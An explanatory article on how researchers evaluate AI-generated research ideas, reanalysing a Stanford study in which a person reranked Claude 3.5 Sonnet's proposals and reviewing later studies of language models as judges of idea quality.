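# Human Reranking of AI-Generated Ideas as an Upper-Bound Estimate

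## The experiment that added a human-selected condition

Some evaluations of AI-generated ideas include human reranking. An AI system produces a large batch of ideas, a person picks the best ones, and expert judges score those picks alongside human-written ideas and the AI system's own top-ranked ideas. The scores for the person's picks estimate how good the system's output could look if its own ranking were better. The design goes back to *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a large Stanford experiment with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The ideas were for research in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, published the study in 2025.

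### Generating many ideas and keeping a few

Long before language models existed, organisations collected possible solutions to a problem and developed only a few of them. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Ulrich, Girotra and Terwiesch (2010) objected that earlier research on groups had measured the number of ideas a group produced or their average quality, when most organisations want a few great ideas. In their theory, four variables govern the quality of the best ideas a group identifies: the average quality of its ideas, their number, how widely their quality varies, and how well the group can tell the good ones from the bad. A group that cannot judge quality picks at random, so it gains nothing from having more ideas or more varied ones, and only their average quality matters.

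Anyone can easily get a thousand answers from a language model by running it on the same request a thousand times with a little randomness. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much this repeated sampling helps. They separated coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right, from precision, how often one can then identify the right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The software's own tests selected among the attempts.

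Brown and colleagues had no such tests for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so they tried voting among the answers and using a second model to score them. With the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%, so it still missed more than half of the problems that had a correct answer available.

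Those are 2024 models, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. *ScaleDiag* (2026) covers four newer models that locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen. Picking a correct answer whenever one appeared in eight attempts would have raised their accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over the model's default answer. The correct location often appeared only once or twice in the eight, so choosing from the largest cluster of answers tended to miss it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the term "identifiability gap" for the set of problems that a model can solve but whose correct solutions it cannot pick out.

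*Perfect selection*, which researchers often call oracle selection, means picking the candidates whose real quality is highest. A perfect selector always picks a right answer when one exists, so its success rate equals the coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) treats that rate as the ceiling and measures real selectors by how far they fall short of it.

Research ideas are a harder case than maths problems, because they come with no answer key and their quality is a matter of degree. The same split still applies, though. Call all the distinct ideas that an AI system has generated for a task, before anyone selects any, the *idea pool*. An *automatic ranker* is the model or procedure that puts the pool in order without human help. The result of the whole process then has two parts:

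average quality of the selected ideas = average quality of the pool + selection gain

The *selection gain* is the average quality of the selected ideas minus the average quality of the whole pool. Suppose a system keeps two ideas from a pool of ten whose true qualities run from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. A perfect ranker would keep the 9 and the 10, which average 9.5, for a gain of 4. A mediocre ranker might keep the 6 and the 9, for a gain of 2. A ranker that picks at random gains nothing on average. How much of the possible gain a selector achieves depends on its *ranker validity* (ρ), the correlation between its scores and the ideas' true quality.

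Someone who sees only the two selected ideas cannot tell how much of their quality is due to the pool and how much to the ranker. An average of 7.5 could come from a strong pool and a useless ranker, or from a weak pool and an excellent ranker.

### The ideas

Si and colleagues suspected that only a small fraction of a model's ideas would be good, so they designed their system to generate as many as possible and had a ranker pick out the good ones. They cited Brown and colleagues in support.

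The researchers restricted the study to prompting research, the search for better ways to word and structure requests to language models. They wanted ideas that people could later carry out, and prompting projects need little computing hardware. They took seven topics from the calls for papers of recent NLP conferences: reducing social bias, generating code, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics, and getting models to express uncertainty properly.

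The AI ideas came from an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to do a job in steps. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. For each topic, the agent searched the academic database Semantic Scholar and collected up to 120 papers. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. The prompt included six example ideas and, half of the time, ten of the retrieved papers. It also included the titles of earlier ideas, with an instruction to avoid repeating them.

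The agent repeated ideas anyway, and after the researchers removed those that were too similar to others, about 200 of the 4,000 remained. The agent expanded these into full proposals and dropped about 1% of them for lack of novelty or feasibility. That left roughly 200 per topic, or about 1,400 in all. An automatic ranker, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs.

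The human ideas came from 49 NLP researchers at 26 institutions, including 36 PhD students. Each wrote one idea without AI tools. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, with a further $1,000 for the five highest-scoring ideas. The experimenters excluded a fiftieth submission because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing paper's abstract.

A straight comparison of the two piles would have measured a good deal besides the quality of the ideas. An AI system might drift towards safe topics, or a reviewer might simply like the way people write. Si and colleagues took several precautions:

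- Writers chose their own topic, and for every human idea on a topic the AI side supplied one on the same topic. Each condition (each group of ideas under comparison) therefore has 11 ideas on factual accuracy, 10 on multilingual tasks, 4 on mathematics and so on, up to 49.
- Everyone, including the agent, filled in the same template, which runs from the title and problem statement through the method and a step-by-step experiment plan to a fallback plan in case the method fails.
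- A language model rewrote all the ideas into one style. Si then checked every human proposal by hand to make sure that its content had survived. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

The precautions did not remove every difference. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI ones nearly 1,200.

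### The reviewers

Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where any idea came from. Most were PhD students, and 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Twenty-four had also written an idea, but none of them reviewed their own. Each researcher reviewed two to seven ideas, including at least one human idea and one AI idea, and spent about half an hour on each. Every idea got two to four reviews, for a total of 298 unique reviews.

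On the review form, reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, and expected effectiveness, and gave it an overall score on the same scale. They justified each score in writing. The researchers described what the numbers meant so that reviewers would use them in roughly the same way. For instance, an overall score of 6 meant that an idea was marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference.

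These are *ideation scores*, which reviewers gave based on the written proposal alone, before anyone had run the experiments. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later collected *execution scores*, which rate the finished project, for some of the same ideas. In the 2024 study, reviewers judged the ideas in both AI conditions more novel than the human-written ones.

### Why a person also picked

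The experiment had two AI conditions because the researchers did not trust their own ranker, Si explained in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*). The basic design compared human ideas with the AI ideas that the agent ranked highest. But the ranker made mistakes and could miss some really good ideas, so a low score for the AI condition might reflect poor selection more than poor ideas.

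The paper gives the same reason. The ranker was "still far from perfect", so Si, the first author, went through the agent's proposals and chose 49 himself to "better estimate the upper-bound quality of AI ideas". This is the original form of human reranking, in which a person replaces the automatic ranker and orders or picks from the same pool. It is also a kind of *elicitation*, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of during an evaluation. The paper labels Si's selection "AI Ideas + Human Rerank" and the ranker's top ideas "AI Ideas". The plainer names *human-selected condition* and *AI-selected condition* make it easier to remember that the agent generated all the ideas in both.

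Si was the only selector. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the job "takes forever" and that he did not look at the AI ranking while doing it. Starting from that ranking would likely have made his own similar to it. He was not neutral, though, because the paper discloses that he expected beforehand that the AI ideas would beat the human ones, while Yang and Hashimoto expected no difference.

According to the paper's main text, 17 of the 49 ideas Si picked were also among the ranker's 49, though an appendix table lists 18. This overlap probably explains why the review counts for the three conditions (119, 109 and 109) add up to 337, which is 39 more than the 298 unique reviews. Reviews of shared ideas were presumably counted once in each AI condition.

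### What each comparison tests

To compare the three conditions in pairs, let *m* be the average quality of the idea pool, *a* the selection gain of the automatic ranker, *p* the selection gain of the person, and *h* the average quality of the human-written ideas. Reviewers' scores serve as a proxy for true quality throughout.

The difference between the AI-selected and human-written conditions is (*m* + *a*) − *h*. It measures how the whole automated system would perform without human help. If the AI-selected ideas score lower, the comparison cannot show whether the generator or the ranker is the cause.

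Subtracting the AI-selected average from the human-selected average gives (*m* + *p*) − (*m* + *a*) = *p* − *a*. The pool average *m* cancels because both selections take the same number of ideas per topic from the same pool. The difference therefore compares the ranker with one particular person and doesn't measure whether the ideas are any good. It could be large even in a very poor pool, if the person was much better than the ranker at finding the least poor ideas. Only about two thirds of each set can contribute to the difference, because the remaining ideas are in both sets.

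Si and colleagues added the human-selected condition to compare it with the human-written one, a difference of (*m* + *p*) − *h*. This comparison removes the weak ranker, but it tests the generator together with an NLP researcher who is willing to read about 1,400 proposals.

The human-written ideas had no comparable selection behind them. The AI side submitted about 3.5% of its pool, while each writer submitted one idea. In a later survey, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submission in about the top 43% of all their past ideas, so *h* is closer to a typical idea from these writers than to their best.

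## How much human selection raised the scores

Human selection raised the average overall score of the AI ideas by about half a point on the ten-point scale, and raised the other four scores by much less. The table shows the averages Si and colleagues published, with every review counted equally. The last column is the human-selected average minus the AI-selected average.

| Score (1–10) | Human-written | AI-selected | Human-selected | Gain from human selection |
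|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 | +0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 | +0.27 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 | +0.10 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 | +0.08 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 | +0.49 |

The human-selected AI ideas scored higher than the human-written ones by 0.97 points on novelty and 0.66 on the overall score. The ideas selected by the automated system already led by 0.80 on novelty but only 0.17 on the overall score, and Si added the rest by replacing the automated ranker. So the finding that AI ideas seem more novel hardly depends on human selection, while a claim that they are better overall depends mostly on it.

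Length does not explain the difference between the two AI sets. The human-selected proposals averaged 1,174 words and the AI-selected ones 1,186.

### The lead over human-written ideas

Reviews of the same idea are not fully independent, and some reviewers are harsher than others. Si and colleagues therefore analysed the scores in four ways. They counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, compared the conditions within each reviewer's scores, and fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for reviewers, ideas and topics together.

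The next table gives each AI set's lead over the human-written ideas on the overall score. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Analysis | AI-selected lead | Human-selected lead |
|---|---|---|
| By review | +0.17 (p = 1.00) | +0.66 (p = 0.04) |
| By idea | +0.14 (p = 1.00) | +0.63 (p = 0.06) |
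| By reviewer | +0.24 (p = 0.36) | +0.66 (p = 0.01) |
| Mixed-effects model | +0.14 (p = 0.64) | +0.61 (p = 0.056) |

The AI-selected ideas are not close to statistical significance in any analysis. The human-selected ideas reach it in two analyses and narrowly miss it in the other two, but the model's p-values are not corrected for the number of scores tested.

Si told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his adviser had agreed to draw a conclusion only if it held in every test they ran. The novelty result meets that standard for both AI sets. The excitement result meets it for the human-selected set, but falls short in one test for the AI-selected set, when analyzed by idea (p = 0.08). The overall score result doesn't meet it for either set.

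In the same interview, Si mentioned that when he merged all the ideas and sorted them by overall score, nine of the top ten came from the AI. That is less striking given that the study had 81 different AI ideas (17 were in both AI sets) and only 49 human ones. Ten ideas picked at random would include about six from the AI on average, and nine or more about one time in twenty.

### The comparison between the two AI sets

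Si and colleagues tested each AI condition against the human-written ideas but didn't test the two AI conditions against each other. Two remarks in the paper still depend on that missing comparison. They cite the human-selected set's higher scores as a reason for caution about using language models to judge ideas, and they conclude from the reranking results that "even naive human-AI collaboration approaches can be effective".

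If one set of AI ideas beats the human-written ideas significantly and another does not, the first set is not necessarily better than the second. On expected effectiveness, the AI-selected ideas led the human-written ones by 0.31 points in the mixed-effects model (p = 0.027). The human-selected ideas had a higher average and led by 0.38 points, but their lead was not significant (p = 0.114) because the estimate was less precise.

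The published figures allow a direct, if rough, test. Each average comes with a standard error, which measures how far it would typically stray from the true value by chance. By review, the standard errors on the overall score are 0.16 for the AI-selected set and 0.17 for the human-selected set. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.16² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.23

Dividing the gap of 0.49 by its standard error gives a t statistic of about 2.1 (p ≈ 0.04). When calculated by idea, the standard errors of the two means are 0.19 and 0.18, which gives a t of about 1.9 (p ≈ 0.06).

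Neither figure accounts for the study having five scores, any of which might have shown a gap by chance. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The paper's own p-values are consistent with multiplying by five, and doing the same here gives about 0.2 by review and 0.3 by idea. That may be too strict, since the overall score is the natural one to focus on, and a researcher who had committed to it in advance could fairly skip the correction. The gaps on the other four scores are not close to significant with or without the correction, with t statistics by review ranging from 0.4 to 1.1.

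The comparison within reviewers makes the benefit of human selection even less clear. The AI-selected ideas led human-written ideas by 0.94 points on novelty and 0.42 on expected effectiveness, slightly more than the human-selected ideas, which led by 0.86 and 0.39. These reversals are tiny, and the averages come from partly different groups of 70 and 65 reviewers, but they show how little the two sets differ on those scores. On the overall score, the human-selected ideas kept a clear advantage, with a lead of 0.66 points over human-written ideas, compared with 0.24 for the AI-selected ideas.

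The overall score also rose more than the rise in excitement would predict. Across the study, the two scores were closely correlated (0.85), so a rise of 0.27 in excitement would normally go with a rise of around 0.23 in the overall score. The actual rise was twice that. Perhaps Si recognised some merit that the other four scores don't capture, such as a proposal's coherence. Or perhaps half of the gain is luck, which is easily possible with a standard error of 0.23.

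### The ideas that both selectors picked

The two AI sets share 17 of the 49 ideas, but the test above treats them as if they had none in common. The paper's appendix table puts the overlap at 18, but the difference barely affects what follows.

The whole gap must therefore come from the 32 ideas that Si chose in place of 32 of the ranker's. Spread over those alone, it is larger:

0.49 × 49 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.75 points per swapped idea

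With 18 shared ideas, the figure would be 0.77. So where Si overruled the ranker, his choices scored about three quarters of a point higher on average. One point can move an idea from just below a major conference's acceptance threshold to just above it.

The overlap also makes the evidence somewhat stronger than it appears in the simple test. The shared ideas cannot produce a chance difference between the sets, so only the swapped ideas add noise. If the swapped ideas vary as much as the full sets do, the by-idea t statistic rises from 1.9 to about 2.3 and p falls to about 0.02, or 0.12 after correction for five scores. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is then roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points. Human selection probably helped, but the data are about as consistent with a trivial improvement as with a large one.

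Si and colleagues read the overlap of 17 ideas as a sign of "discrepancy" between the ranker and the human expert. Whether 17 is low depends on how many ideas two selectors would share by chance. If each picked *n* ideas at random from the same 200 proposals on a topic, they would share *n*²/200 on average. For the ten multilingual ideas, that is 100/200, or half an idea. The seven topics needed 4, 9, 5, 10, 11, 4 and 6 ideas. The squares of those numbers add up to 395, so the expected overlap for the whole study is 395/200, or about 2.

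The two selections shared 17 ideas, more than eight times the overlap expected from random picks. The chance of two random selectors sharing 17 or more is below one in a billion. The pool size of 200 proposals per topic is an approximate average, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Random picks would be expected to share 17 ideas only if the pool held about 23 proposals per topic.

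The two selectors therefore agreed a great deal, even though most of their final picks differed. Each kept only a small fraction of the pool, so small differences in judgement could change which proposals they picked. If both selectors' judgements of the pool followed a bell curve, a correlation of roughly 0.7 between them would produce this much overlap. Si had not seen the ranker's order, so the agreement did not come from copying, but it may still reflect shared preferences more than quality. For instance, both might favour proposals with a tidy experiment plan, whether or not the underlying idea is good.

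Agreement varied by topic:

| Topic | Ideas needed | Picked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4 | 2 |
| Coding | 9 | 4 |
| Safety | 5 | 2 |
| Multilingual | 10 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 11 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 6 | 1 |

The topics of factual accuracy and uncertainty account for 14 of the 31 swaps in this table. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that the AI ideas on uncertainty were his personal favourites, but the numbers are far too small to show that he did better on topics where he had stronger opinions. Still, a gain that comes largely from two topics might not appear in a study of other topics.

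### Fewer weak ideas, but no better best idea

An average can go up because the best ideas get better or because the worst ones disappear. Si and colleagues published the lowest and highest score in each set, after averaging the reviews of each idea:

| Score | AI-selected, lowest to highest | Human-selected, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.50 to 8.33 | 3.00 to 8.33 |
| Excitement | 2.50 to 7.33 | 1.00 to 7.33 |
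| Feasibility | 2.50 to 8.50 | 4.00 to 9.00 |
| Expected effectiveness | 2.00 to 7.50 | 3.00 to 7.50 |
| Overall | 1.50 to 7.50 | 2.00 to 7.50 |

The highest scores are the same for Si's picks and the ranker's on everything except feasibility, probably because both picked the top-scoring ideas. So none of Si's picks beat the ranker's best on the overall score. The lowest scores were higher among Si's picks on everything except excitement.

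This matters for the upper bound because, if only the few best ideas count, as Ulrich, Girotra and Terwiesch argued, human selection added nothing that the reviewers could detect. It did improve the typical pick, raising the median overall score from 5.0 to 5.5. The extreme scores are weak evidence, though, since each comes from a single idea with two to four reviews. The human-selected set may have contained a better idea that drew a harsh reviewer.

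### No random draw from the pool

The study has no condition that measures the AI's ideas before selection, so we can't tell how much either selector improved on chance. The published scores are consistent with very different gains. If the average proposal in the pool would have scored 4.8 overall, about the same as the human-written ideas, then the ranker added almost nothing and Si added about half a point. If the average would have scored 4.0, considerably below the human-written ideas, then the ranker added 0.85 points and Si added 1.34.

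The overlap between the two selectors' choices doesn't show how much human selection raised the scores, because two selectors can agree and both be poor judges of what reviewers will like. The gap between the AI conditions doesn't show this either, because the pool's average cancels out when one condition's score is subtracted from the other's.

The researchers could have fixed this problem by adding a fourth condition, in which the same reviewers scored 49 AI-generated proposals drawn at random, with the same number per topic. Subtracting this set's average score from those of the AI-ranked and human-reranked sets would show how much each selector raised the scores, and comparing it with the human-written set would test the generator alone. At $25 per review, the extra 109 reviews would have added only about $2,700 to a study that paid its human participants around $30,000 in total.

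However, 49 ideas per condition is a small sample for estimating the ranker's gain. Given how much the ideas' overall scores varied, a study would need about 110 ideas in each of two separate sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.49 at the usual significance threshold, even without correcting for multiple scores. With 49, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 or more. A random draw in the original study would have given a useful but probably imprecise estimate.

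### One selector, who was also an author

The human-selected condition depends on Si's judgement alone. The standard errors reflect variation among ideas and reviewers, but not among selectors, so even a highly significant result would show only that Si's picks beat the ranker's. Another NLP researcher might have found much better ideas in the same pool, or done no better than the ranker.

If several experts each picked 49 ideas independently, the average of their results would estimate how much a typical expert adds, and the spread would show how much the result depends on who picks. The overlap between their picks would also provide a benchmark for the 17 ideas that both Si and the ranker picked. If two experts shared only 17 picks, the ranker agreed with Si as much as another expert would, but if they shared 35, the ranker missed many ideas that experts agree on.

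The obstacle is the amount of reading, since 1,400 proposals of nearly 1,200 words each come to more than 1.6 million words. The researchers could have divided the topics among a dozen people, with at least two for each topic. That would have kept the workload manageable while still separating one person's taste from expert judgement in general.

Si was also an author who expected the AI ideas to win, which is a different problem. His enthusiasm is partly an advantage for an upper-bound estimate, because it gave him a strong reason to search the pool thoroughly. It also could not change the scores directly, because the blind reviewers did not know which ideas he had chosen.

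Even with blind reviewing, three things could each have raised the scores of the AI ideas Si selected without those ideas being any better. Si and his co-authors wrote the review form, so he knew how it defined a high score and could choose with those definitions in mind. If he read the human-written proposals before choosing, he also knew what the AI ideas would be compared with. And 25 of the 79 reviewers came from Stanford, his own university, and may share his tastes. The researchers avoided giving reviewers ideas by writers from their own institution, but AI ideas have no institution, so this rule didn't stop Stanford reviewers from scoring Si's picks.

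Outside selectors would solve most of this problem if they knew neither the hypothesis nor the human-written ideas and had not helped write the review form. The team could also have done an easier check itself. If Yang or Hashimoto, who did not share Si's expectation, had picked a set of ideas, the results would have shown whether the selector's expectations mattered.

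## How the automatic ranker works and where it fails

The ranker that Si replaced compared two proposals at a time and picked the better one, rather than scoring each out of ten. A tournament turned those picks into a ranking. Si and colleagues had first asked language models to predict the review scores of real conference papers, but the predictions were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual scores well. The models did better when asked to choose between two papers.

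### Choosing the model

To test candidate models, the researchers needed ideas that experts had already judged. They collected 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, along with their review scores and acceptance decisions, and converted each paper into the study's proposal template. They then randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked each model which paper had been accepted.

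Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (63.5%) and GPT-4o (61.1%). Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without either.

### From pairs to a ranking

For a topic with 200 proposals, comparing every pair would take 19,900 comparisons. A Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess, needs far fewer. Each round pairs proposals with similar running totals, and the winner of each pair gains a point. After five rounds, or about 500 comparisons, every proposal has a total between 0 and 5, and the totals give the ranking.

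Take eight ideas, from A (the best) to H (the worst), and a judge that never makes a mistake. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–E, B–F, C–G, D–H | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | A, C, E, G |
| 3 | A–C, B–E, D–G, F–H | A, B, D, F |

A finishes with 3 points; B, C and D with 2 each; E, F and G with 1 each; and H with 0. This order is correct apart from the ties, and it took 12 comparisons instead of 28.

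Suppose the judge makes one mistake and prefers E to A in the first round. A joins the other losers, beats F, and then beats D in the last round. B finishes first with 3 points, while A, C and E tie for second with 2. If a random draw breaks the tie, someone who wants the best two ideas gets B but has only a one in three chance of getting A.

Ties matter more in the real tournament. Because each round pairs proposals with the same score, about half of each group wins. With 200 proposals, about 6 end with five wins, 31 with four, and 62 with three. The pattern would be the same if the judge chose winners at random, so a perfect record is weak evidence of an idea's quality without separate evidence that the judge is good.

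Three topics also needed more ideas than they had proposals with perfect records. Coding needed 9, multilingual tasks 10 and factual accuracy 11. By this estimate, about 11 of the ranker's 49 ideas came from groups of roughly 31 proposals tied at four wins, so they had to be selected by something other than win count.

### The validation on conference papers

Si and colleagues also ran the whole tournament on the 1,200 ICLR submissions and looked up the real review scores of the ten papers at the top and the ten at the bottom. They tried one to six rounds:

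| Average review score | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten papers | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Bottom ten papers | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

The researchers chose five rounds because the score gap between the top ten and bottom ten papers was largest there. The top ten scored higher every time, so the rankings clearly reflected something reviewers cared about. The case for five rounds is weaker. After one round, 600 papers are tied for first place, and after five rounds about 38 still are, so each "top ten" is drawn from a larger tied group. If a paper's average score typically lies about a point from the mean, chance would move the gap between two groups of ten by about 0.45 points. The gap's rise from 0.95 to 1.73 and its fall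 back to 1.30 could be mostly luck. Since the researchers picked the number of rounds with the largest gap and measured that gap on the same papers, 1.73 is probably too high.

The test also compares the top and bottom of the ranking. Selecting ideas for a study is harder, because the ranker must separate excellent proposals from merely good ones.

### Close to chance on the study's own ideas

After collecting the expert reviews, the researchers used them to check the ranker on the study's own ideas. They took the top and bottom quarters of all the ideas, human and AI, by average review score. A model's judgement counted as correct if it scored a top-quarter idea above the median of its own scores or a bottom-quarter idea below it. The pairwise ranker was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

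The ranker was still the best of the five automatic judges in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.7% when it rated ideas directly. GPT-4o scored 50.0% with direct ratings and 45.0% with pairwise comparisons. The automated reviewer from the AI Scientist, a system that tries to automate whole research projects, scored 43.3%.

These differences are small. All five percentages are multiples of 1/60, so the test set probably had 60 ideas, which would mean the ranker got 32 right and the worst judge 26. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval around 53.3% runs from about 41% to 66%. The test therefore can't distinguish the ranker from random guessing, or from the human reviewers, who agreed with each other 56.1% of the time on a similar measure. A true accuracy of 71.4% is unlikely, though, because a judge that accurate would get 32 or fewer right less than 1% of the time.

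The ranker's results on the conference papers and on the study's ideas differ partly because the scoring method changed. Picking the accepted paper from a pair is a different task from placing single ideas above or below a median. Several other possible explanations are more interesting.

**Papers are written after the experiments.** Converting a paper into a proposal removes its results, but the method has already passed the authors' own tests. Many ideas that failed never became submissions. The ICLR reviewers had also seen the results when they scored the papers, whereas reviewers of a bare proposal had to guess them. The proposal reviewers agreed with each other less than the ICLR reviewers, whose agreement on the same measure was 71.9%.

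**One generator produces similar ideas.** Conference submissions come from thousands of people with different skills and interests, but the pool of ideas came from one model with one prompt, and many of them were very similar. For example, the ideas on uncertainty included "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Their similarity score was 0.77, just under the 0.8 at which the researchers discarded an idea as a duplicate. Choosing between two such ideas is much harder than choosing between an accepted paper and a rejected one.

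**The model's training data may have included some of the ICLR papers.** ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024, five months before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the data could also have included signs of how well the papers had done. It could not have included the study's new ideas.

**Selection had already removed most of the weak AI ideas.** The experts reviewed only AI ideas that the ranker had ranked highly, that Si had picked, or both. They never saw the proposals that the ranker had put at the bottom. If the ranker was good at spotting bad proposals but poor at ordering good ones, this test would show only the weakness.

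Because of the last point, 53.3% probably understates how well the ranker sorted the full pool, and 71.4% probably overstates it. A value in between would also fit better with the 17 ideas that the ranker and Si both picked, although that overlap could reflect preferences that the reviewers don't share.

### Newer judges

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones do better in most tests. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare AI-generated ideas in pairs without knowing which system had written them. The ideas came from 14 language models and from five research agents, each built on two different models. For each task, every system had to propose a new method using only the titles and abstracts of the references in a real paper. The researchers made over 6,000 comparisons. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea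 they would rather invest time and resources in.

Chen and colleagues then had 14 language models judge the same pairs. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts most often, at 72.56%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 68.78%. Most of the others were in the low to mid 60s, and GPT-4o came last at 59.52%. Feasibility was the hardest criterion to judge, with only three models exceeding 60%. This is a serious weakness in a ranker, because a well-written proposal can depend on an experiment that nobody could run.

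The largest study found weaker agreement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 26 models to generate hypotheses from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked each preprint's authors to rate hypotheses based on their own paper on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt them. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

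Three models rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Prompting a model to use the scientist's own ideas to take on their perspective usually helped a little. But it made the web-searching model worse at judging novelty when the literature it found conflicted with the scientist's view of what was new.

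Bao and colleagues also tested simpler measures of novelty, such as how many word sequences an idea shares with its background text and how low a probability a language model assigns to its wording. All of these measures performed near chance on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently. So did three leading reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer.

#### Training a judge on expert ratings

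In the same study, Bao and colleagues had more success with a judge trained for the task. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score for each quality. Training pushes the preferred hypothesis's score above the other's, and pushes harder when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

When tested on scientists' ratings that were not in its training data, the biology version of the ranker chose correctly in 69% of pairs on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%. The off-the-shelf reward models scored between 47% and 55%.

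Training added roughly 3 to 8 points over the best prompted judge, a web-searching o4-mini that scored 59% to 61% when the researchers simply asked it which of two hypotheses was better. Prompted answers also changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. But training needs plenty of data. The chemistry version had far fewer ratings to learn from and got only 48% of pairs right on feasibility.

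#### Two more favourable results

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *LigBench*. They reduced papers from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, another major machine learning conference, to short summaries of the aim, main advance, methods and experimental design. They asked models to choose between papers on similar themes and checked the answers against the original review scores, adjusted for differences between conferences. GPT-5 picked the paper with the better overall rating in 82.0% of 269 pairs, while GPT-4o did so in only 54.9%.

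Training helped here as well. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 50.6% to 75.5% after learning from 15,000 other pairs, with written explanations from a larger model.

But these are published papers again, with the same advantages that may have inflated the 2024 ranker's results. When Wang and colleagues asked PhD-level AI researchers to compare 100 pairs of ideas, the model's choice matched theirs on overall rating in 71% of pairs. The drop could mean that the researchers' opinions were noisier than averaged review scores, or that the model had partly learned how the published papers had fared.

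In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of finished research. An automated system had turned ideas into experiments and written reports on the experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The reports also included experimental results, which a ranker of raw ideas would not have.

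### Why these percentages do not line up

Newer models are probably better judges. GPT-4o finished last in Ideation Arena and far behind GPT-5 in LigBench, and those comparisons used the same pairs for every model. The increase from 53% in 2024 to 82% in 2026 is harder to attribute to better models, because almost everything else also changed between studies.

| Study | What the model judged | Reference | Best prompted judge | Agreement between people |
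|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Human and AI proposals, top and bottom quarters | Average of two to four reviews | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | AI proposals from 24 systems | Researchers' votes | 72.56% | 56.8% |
| Bao and colleagues | AI hypotheses based on one paper | That paper's author | 61% | 61.0%, from conference reviews |
| Wang and colleagues | Summaries of published papers | Conference review scores | 82.0% | Not measured |
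| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on finished experiments | Five experts per pair | 68% | 58% |

The way ties are counted can by itself change a score by 20 points. In Ideation Arena, a tie between two ideas counts as half right. Bao and colleagues dropped pairs that the scientist had rated equally, but a model that rated both hypotheses the same apparently got no credit. When the researchers turned Gemini 2.5 Flash's separate ratings into choices, it scored 30% on novelty, far worse than guessing, but it scored 53% when they asked it to choose directly. The model had probably given many pairs the same rating rather than preferring the wrong hypotheses.

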